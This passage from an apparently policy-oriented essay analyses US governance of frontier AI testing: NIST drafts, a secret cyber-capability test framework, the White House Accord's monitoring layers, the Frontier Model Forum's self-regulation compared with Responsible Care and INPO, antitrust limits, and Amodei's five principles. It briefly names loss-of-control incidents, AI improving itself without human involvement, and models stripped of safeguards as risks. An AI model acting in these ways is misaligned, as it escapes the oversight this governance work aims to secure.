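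If NIST accepted the Forum's proposal and ISO and IEC adopted the text, the Forum's terms would become part of an international standard, which SB 53 lists separately from industry best practices. That was still a distant prospect in the summer of 2026. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026) reports that the first zero draft, released in July, covered documentation. NIST had not released a zero draft on testing a year after publishing its outline for one.

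NIST has released other drafts on evaluation in the meantime. ExecutiveGov reported that one of them, AI 800-2, covers automated benchmarks for language models, with comments due by the end of March 2026. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes another, a four-stage method for designing evaluations around an organisation's own objectives. This method may lead to better tests, but tests designed for each organisation will be hard to compare.

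### The unpublished US framework for testing hacking ability

The US government has moved faster on cyberattacks. An executive order of 2 June 2026 gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' advanced cyber capabilities. According to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026), they also had to set a threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials.

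Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that the White House had finished the framework by early August. The tests, which take place before a model's wider release, measure how well it can carry out cyberattacks, and companies can decline to take part. De Mooy (2026) writes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that the order provides for government access to a model for up to 30 days before release.

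The administration doesn't plan to publish the framework, so the public doesn't know which models it covers, where the thresholds are or which "trusted partners" get early access, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). In Fortune's *White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026), Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objects to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

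The usual reasons for keeping test questions and detailed results secret apply here, but less so to the general definition of a covered model or the consequences of crossing the threshold. The secrecy also prevents outsiders from knowing whether officials used the Forum's February 2026 report on cyber thresholds, or whether they mean the same things by its terms.

The companies may also be less free to refuse than "voluntary" suggests. In June the government had forced Anthropic to take two models offline by restricting who could use them. Even if the framework contains no penalty for refusing, developers know that officials have such powers.

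### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which some accounts list as xAI. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it, the accord asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control:

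- internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who also checks them;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and ensures that the company fixes the problems they find.

The accord came with no dates, but the White House published some on 3 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

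| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an in-house safety-monitoring team, engage an outside auditor, and publish a plan and schedule for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls, and try to convene an independent board committee to check compliance |

The companies must hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. An auditor who starts promptly may have no finished standard to apply, and audits have no completion deadline. The standards are also internal, so six companies could each meet the January deadline with a different set of standards.

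Two executives of auditing firms have pointed to the lack of rules for auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit them, and Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) warns that careless auditors could undercut careful ones. The gap is real, though both executives' firms would benefit from rules that favour established auditors.

No one can enforce the accord in court. Trump called it "morally binding" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*) and told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). According to the accord, turning its measures into law may eventually make sense. California might be able to enforce parts of it sooner if a signatory wrote its promises into the framework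 it publishes under SB 53.

The Forum appears to have no role in the accord. Published accounts of the text and deadlines don't mention one, and two of the Forum's six members, Amazon and Microsoft, didn't sign. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, relays reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, conceived the accord and circulated the draft, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and administration officials helped shape it. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, which closely matches the Forum's first mandate. The four that belong to the Forum could bring its briefs to those meetings, but nothing obliges them to. The 2023 pledge, by contrast, called for a forum of some kind.

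### When to turn practice into rules

The best argument for waiting is that early methods often turn out to be wrong. The Forum told NIST in 2024 that the science of measuring AI safety was "still relatively immature" and that best practices would have to change as knowledge improved. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, for example, have all dropped their rules that used effective compute to decide when to test. A law that had copied one of those rules would now require companies to use a method that its inventors had abandoned.

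The opposing worry is that companies will agree only on what all of them already find acceptable. Suppose six developers are negotiating a minimum number of expert hours for testing each model, and the highest minimums they would accept are 10, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. If everyone has to agree, the minimum will be 10 hours, although four of the six would have accepted 40. Something like this happened when the Forum, for lack of consensus, left elicitation methods out of the public tier in its brief on reporting biology evaluations. If a court used that brief to decide what "industry-consensus best practices" are, the omission would favour companies that disclose little.

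Early wording also tends to spread. The U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a federal bill, repeats some of SB 53's definitions almost word for word. But lawmakers can make the rules stricter when they copy them. California requires companies to report a theft of model weights or a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, and the federal bill drops that condition from its definition of a critical safety incident.

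*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by ARI, an advocacy group that favours AI regulation, proposes a way to set rules early and improve them later. Agencies would have the authority to start formal standard-setting and require companies to follow the resulting standards, which could include minimum safety measures drawn from industry practice. Under California's weaker arrangement, a state department must review a few of SB 53's definitions, such as "frontier model", every year from 2027, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature.

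ARI's approach is better suited to a field that changes this fast, if the agency has enough expertise to judge what companies tell it. Under it, lawmakers could already require developers to report basic facts about each test, such as the date, the model version, the safeguards and tools, the number of attempts and the scoring rule. Those facts will matter whichever testing methods prevail. Token budgets, expert hours and the meaning of "significant" help are much less settled, and an agency could revise rules on them more easily than a legislature could.

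## Can companies govern their own testing?

Until lawmakers settle these questions, companies themselves make most decisions about testing. Under self-governance, or industry self-regulation, the companies in an industry agree on rules for their own conduct instead of having a government impose them. This involves writing the rules, following them, checking whether companies follow them, and penalising those that don't.

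### Which of these tasks the Forum performs

The Forum writes norms, and each member decides whether to follow them. None of the Forum's three mandates mentions monitoring or penalising members. Those tasks fall to assessors the developer chooses, to journalists and researchers, and, for a few duties, to governments.

The Frontier Model Forum's reports contain little that a member could violate. In the executive summary of its report on outside assessors, the Forum writes that developers "may engage" assessors and recommends the practice "where appropriate" or "in appropriate contexts". The summary contains no "must" or "should". The Forum explains that the report describes "current and emerging practices rather than prescribed standards" because no such standards exist yet. That wording is fair for a description of what companies do, but it means a member could release its next model without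 hiring an outside assessor and still be consistent with the report.

The conditions for joining are firmer, since a company must document a track record of safety. Enforcing them after a company joins would be harder, because the board is made up of employees of the six members, and companies would have to judge a competitor before imposing any penalty. The Forum also couldn't afford to do much checking. The laboratory trial with 153 novices cost nearly two-thirds as much as the Forum's operating revenue for 2025.

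### The case for self-governance

Companies have the models and much of the expertise needed to test them. Only Heron's developer can supply a version without safeguards, and its staff know how they trained it. If a government took over all testing now, it would have to hire many of the same people.

Companies can also change their practices quickly, as three of them did when they dropped their rules on effective compute. In Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, several people defend voluntary commitments as a first step that lets policymakers see prototypes of possible laws. Companies' safety frameworks were such a prototype for California's law.

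Finally, companies share the damage when one of them fails. After the 1984 disaster at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands, the whole chemical industry lost public trust. Polls cited in King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) showed that most people didn't distinguish one chemical company from another. If one AI company's model helped someone cause a catastrophe, lawmakers would probably restrict its competitors too. Each company therefore has a selfish reason to care how well the others test.

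Companies can protect their shared reputation without improving safety. King and Lenox point out that a trade association can protect its members by influencing what the public believes instead of fixing the underlying problem.

### Four objections and their replies

Companies can gain an advantage by launching before their competitors. Suppose a full assessment delays a launch by a month, and the developers of Heron and its rival Kestrel each decide whether to complete one. The table gives invented profits in millions of dollars, after subtracting any damage to the industry's reputation.

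| | Kestrel's developer tests fully | Kestrel's developer cuts testing short |
|---|---|---|
| Heron's developer tests fully | Heron 10, Kestrel 10 | Heron 5, Kestrel 14 |
| Heron's developer cuts testing short | Heron 14, Kestrel 5 | Heron 7, Kestrel 7 |

Heron's developer earns more by cutting its test short, whatever Kestrel's developer does. If Kestrel's developer tests fully, Heron's developer earns $14 million by cutting its test short instead of $10 million by testing fully. If Kestrel's developer cuts its test short, the figures are $7 million and $5 million. The same is true for Kestrel's developer. Both therefore cut their tests short and earn $7 million each, although each would have earned $10 million if both had tested fully.

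If every breach were caught and penalized, a penalty of more than $4 million would remove the temptation. If checks catch only one breach in four, the penalty has to exceed $16 million to have the same effect. Better checking can therefore make up for a smaller penalty, but a scheme with no checks or no penalties does not reduce the temptation.

Anthropic's chief executive thinks the benefits to a company of acting responsibly can cover the cost. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top" in which companies copy responsible practices to compete for staff and customers. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them to join, and says those companies then take much more interest in the practice. If such benefits were worth more than $4 million to each developer in the example, both would test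 fully even without a penalty.

But his evidence is his own experience, and he accepts that commercial pressure towards a race to the bottom is "very real". He also acknowledges that the strategy works best for the leading company, but that staying ahead speeds up the whole field.

A second objection is that developers set the tests for their own models and have a financial interest in the results. The usual remedy is to bring in outside assessors such as METR, who have published conclusions that a developer won't like. But these assessors need the developer's consent, and a company has the least reason to consent if it has something to hide.

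Members may also agree only to what they all already do, as in the example of six developers negotiating a minimum number of expert hours. A defender can reply that companies may exceed the minimum a brief sets, as Anthropic did when it gave METR's staff access similar to an employee's. Writing down common practice might also help weaker companies catch up, but only if they follow the brief, and three members didn't follow the Forum's advice to publish example questions.

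Some important developers aren't members, including SpaceX, Nvidia and every Chinese company. The Forum can't make them do anything, though they can read its public briefs, and laws such as California's can cover them whether or not they join. Meserole told Congress about another difficulty, distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one. This transfers the stronger model's abilities but not its safeguards. A member's careful work on Heron would do little to restrain a rival that had copied Heron's abilities this way.

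### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

The US chemical industry tried self-regulation without outside checks. Its main trade group, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, created the Responsible Care programme in October 1989, as the industry was losing public support. The share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. Nash compared the environmental codes of several US trade associations and found that such codes emerged in industries that citizens and government distrusted or considered unsafe.

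Every member had to adopt ten principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices. The codes required these practices but set no targets for results. One called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying an amount, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Members graded their own progress each year, and no outsider had to check the grade. A board member called the association's approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a persistent offender, but it had never done so by the time King and Lenox wrote.

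King and Lenox could measure the results because US law requires factories to report their toxic emissions to a public inventory. They used data from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then estimated what a facility of a given size and type would normally emit. A company counted as improving if its facilities became cleaner relative to similar ones.

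Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to belong to the programme. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half, but after the programme began, members improved more slowly than non-members. Members improved no faster than they had before 1990, while other companies sped up. The difference between the two groups was no longer statistically significant when the researchers controlled for fixed differences between companies, so the study is better evidence that the programme failed to speed up members' improvement than that it slowed them down.

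The study covers only emissions, and members may have done better on other parts of the codes, such as preparing for accidents. They may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier.

King and Lenox attribute the result to two kinds of opportunism. A poor performer can join to hide among better companies (adverse selection), and a member can adopt the rules on paper without doing the work (moral hazard). *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) adds free riding, in which a company enjoys the industry's better reputation without contributing to it. *Policing Pollution* (Cunningham, 1994) had already identified collective action problems in Responsible Care.

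In Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry representative replied to the findings that a new management system had replaced the old codes and that a mandatory security programme now included third-party verification. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King has since listed what effective programmes tend to share: pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, impartial evaluation of compliance, often by third parties, and a forum for revising the rules. The Forum provides the last of these, and outside pressure on its members is growing, but it has no impartial evaluation of whether they comply.

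### The nuclear industry's institute

US nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. King and Lenox cite the scholar Joseph Rees, who judged INPO highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents.

INPO assessed its members itself, but it also had the backing of a government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO twice chose to show the commission an assessment, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. Operators also had less to gain from neglecting safety because there were few of them and regulation limited competition.

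The evidence for INPO's success is weaker than the evidence against Responsible Care. Rees wrote a detailed case study but did not statistically compare members with non-members, and the regulator may deserve much of the credit. Still, the two cases differ in ways that matter for the Forum.

| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO | The Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 160 in the study by 1996 | Fewer | Six |
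| Competition | Ordinary market competition | Limited by regulation | Intense |
| Who checks members | Members grade themselves | The institute and a regulator | Nobody on the Forum's behalf |
| Penalty | Expulsion, never used | Referral to a regulator that can close a plant | None among its mandates |
| Evidence available to outsiders | Public data on emissions | The regulator's inspections | No common measure of safety |

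The Forum resembles INPO in size but Responsible Care in most other respects. Its small size should help, because cooperation is usually easier when a few members value the shared benefit enough to contribute more than their share.

Governments provide some of the missing enforcement. California, for instance, can penalise a large developer that breaks its own published framework. But the Forum, unlike INPO, has no inspection findings to give a regulator. King and Lenox used public emissions data (last row of the table) to discover that Responsible Care wasn't working, and they note that a similar study would be almost impossible in many industries. If the Forum's advice had no effect on safety, outsiders would struggle to find out.

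### Whether AI companies have kept their promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of AI companies' promises. It divides the eight voluntary commitments that the White House secured from 2023 onward into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had outsiders red-team its models. It scores 16 companies on information they had made public by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored each company on each indicator. They agreed on 75.6% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

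The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). These six companies are the members of the Forum, and they averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other ten. Apple came last with 13%, although it had signed only in July 2024.

Some results bear directly on testing. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had documented red teaming in every risk area that the commitments named, and only those two had shared non-public information with the government. The lowest scores were for protecting model weights. Eleven companies, including Meta, scored zero, and the average was 17%. (Wang and colleagues also give an average of 22.9%, but the company scores they report fit only the lower figure.)

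The researchers counted only what companies had published, and most of the commitments didn't require them to publish anything, so a zero doesn't prove that a company broke its promise. A company might protect its model weights well without publishing how. A point shows only that a company had documented a practice, not that it did the work thoroughly.

The gap between members and non-members is also hard to interpret. Companies earned credit on one indicator, sharing information about risks, largely by belonging to the Forum, but a single indicator accounts for at most 3.3 percentage points of the 33.7-point gap. The larger problem is that members are mostly rich companies that build the most advanced models, and they were also early signatories. Of the seven companies that signed in July 2023, only Inflection is outside the Forum, and it scored 37%. One company is too few to separate the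 effect of membership from that of size or commitment. The scores do suggest that the Forum, unlike Responsible Care, hasn't attracted the worst performers, at least on disclosure.

Wang and colleagues had no scores from before 2023, so they couldn't tell whether the promises had changed anyone's behaviour. They recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show that a company had met them, and that companies publish a progress report, for example after six months.

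Companies can also withdraw their promises. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. A November statement called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and its organisers cited this decision among their reasons. In his essay that month, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the technology has great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that.

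The logic is the same as in the Heron and Kestrel example, where a developer that tests fully while its rival doesn't earns the lowest profit. Outsiders can look for evidence that a model has crossed a threshold without adequate safeguards, but they have less to check when a company promises to stop if it changes its mind, because that depends on what its leaders believe.

Anthropic has still slowed down by choice since dropping the commitment, in two ways that it can reverse. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that the company postponed training its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. It also now waits 14 days after training a model before using it for research on more capable ones.

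### What antitrust law allows

A joint rule with penalties could remove the temptation to cut testing short, but it would have to comply with US antitrust law, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts generally treat agreements between competitors to fix prices or limit output as illegal regardless of their benefits, but they weigh the benefits and harms of many other agreements, including most industry standards.

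The developers of Heron and Kestrel would run little legal risk by agreeing to report the number of attempts in each test, but if they agreed that neither would release a new model before June, a court might see two competitors limiting output. Punishing a company that broke the agreement could also cause legal trouble. King and Lenox cite antitrust rules as part of the reason the chemical association had so little control over its members.

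Even public support for slowing AI development can lead to a lawsuit. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. They alleged that the companies' leaders had in effect made an illegal agreement by publicly backing slower development, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026).

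The claim is still only an allegation, and US law generally protects companies that ask the government for new rules, even when they ask together. The plaintiffs would probably need evidence of an agreement beyond the public statements. But whatever its outcome, the case gives company lawyers a reason to discourage joint commitments.

Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver that would let companies discuss safety. Bolt (2026), in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*, reports that Sacks, an adviser to Trump, replied that companies needed no permission to slow down. Sacks is right about a company that acts alone, as Anthropic did when it postponed its own training. But the waiver concerns agreements between companies, which are the only voluntary way to protect a careful developer from a faster rival.

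Companies could also use a waiver to protect their profits. The Patriot Post's opinion piece *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) accused them of wanting to suspend the law so they could "form a cartel". The danger is real, because an agreement to delay new models could reduce competition as well as risk.

Clearer guidance would solve part of the problem. In June, Meserole told Congress that companies need to know what security information they can share under antitrust and export control law. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who responded opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance. Guidance could reassure Forum members that exchanging jailbreaks is lawful, but it couldn't legalise an illegal agreement. Legislation avoids this difficulty because companies can follow the same law without agreeing on anything among themselves.

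### Amodei's proposal and Sacks's objection

On 30 November, Amodei proposed such legislation. "No one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", he wrote, because the defection of a single company could endanger the public. He set out five principles:

1. Companies would assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or begin using one internally, and would have to disclose serious incidents.
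2. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test frontier models for biological, cyber, loss-of-control and other national security risks. The government could block a release, or even internal training or use, through a defined administrative process.
3. Every frontier company would give embedded evaluators roughly the access an employee has.
4. A "speed limit" would prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement.
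5. The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

For the speed limit, Amodei suggested a waiting period before a much more capable model could help build its successors. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) gives its length as 60 to 90 days, four to six times the 14 days Anthropic imposes on itself. A company may accept a longer delay if its rivals have to accept it too.

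Under the proposal, the companies would still do much of the testing but would no longer be responsible for checking or penalties. Other leaders of Forum members called for outside limits that week. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wanted laboratories to prove their safeguards before crossing each new capability threshold, and Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman said there was "no path forward without regulation".

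Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that rules end up serving the companies they are supposed to restrain. He argued that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance but that the plan wouldn't work for the many small, custom models that businesses use. If compliance cost $20 million a year, it would take 4% of revenue at a company with $500 million in revenue but 0.04% at one with $50 billion. Sacks also objected to a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, about a hundredth of the computation used for leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

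An earlier Anthropic proposal from June partly addresses this. It would cover only developers that exceed 10^25 FLOP and also either have more than $500 million in AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development (Quartz, 2026). A start-up below both financial limits would be exempt however much computation it used. Anthropic also wanted an agency to review the criteria at least once a year. But exempting small developers has a drawback, because safety advocates worry about small models too, especially those that anyone can download and strip of safeguards.

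Sacks's concern about motives is harder to dismiss. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, published in September, Karpf (2026) observed that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but questioned whether the industry should police itself at all. A rule that favours Anthropic can still make the public safer. The sensible response to a conflict of interest is to have people without one set the thresholds and choose the evaluators.

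Congress may not act soon. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a "chilly reception outside Anthropic". Democrats will control both houses from January and have promised to make AI a priority, but Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Newsweek he expects the Trump administration to veto any regulation they pass.

Even a mandatory test can have little force if legislators design it badly. In June the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposal to require evaluation by CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, before each release. Under the proposal, CAISI couldn't block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. If companies released ten models and CAISI had the staff to evaluate only four on time, six would reach the public without a completed evaluation. The institute also noted that government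 assessors might be faster than a new industry of private ones, because there are only about five frontier laboratories.
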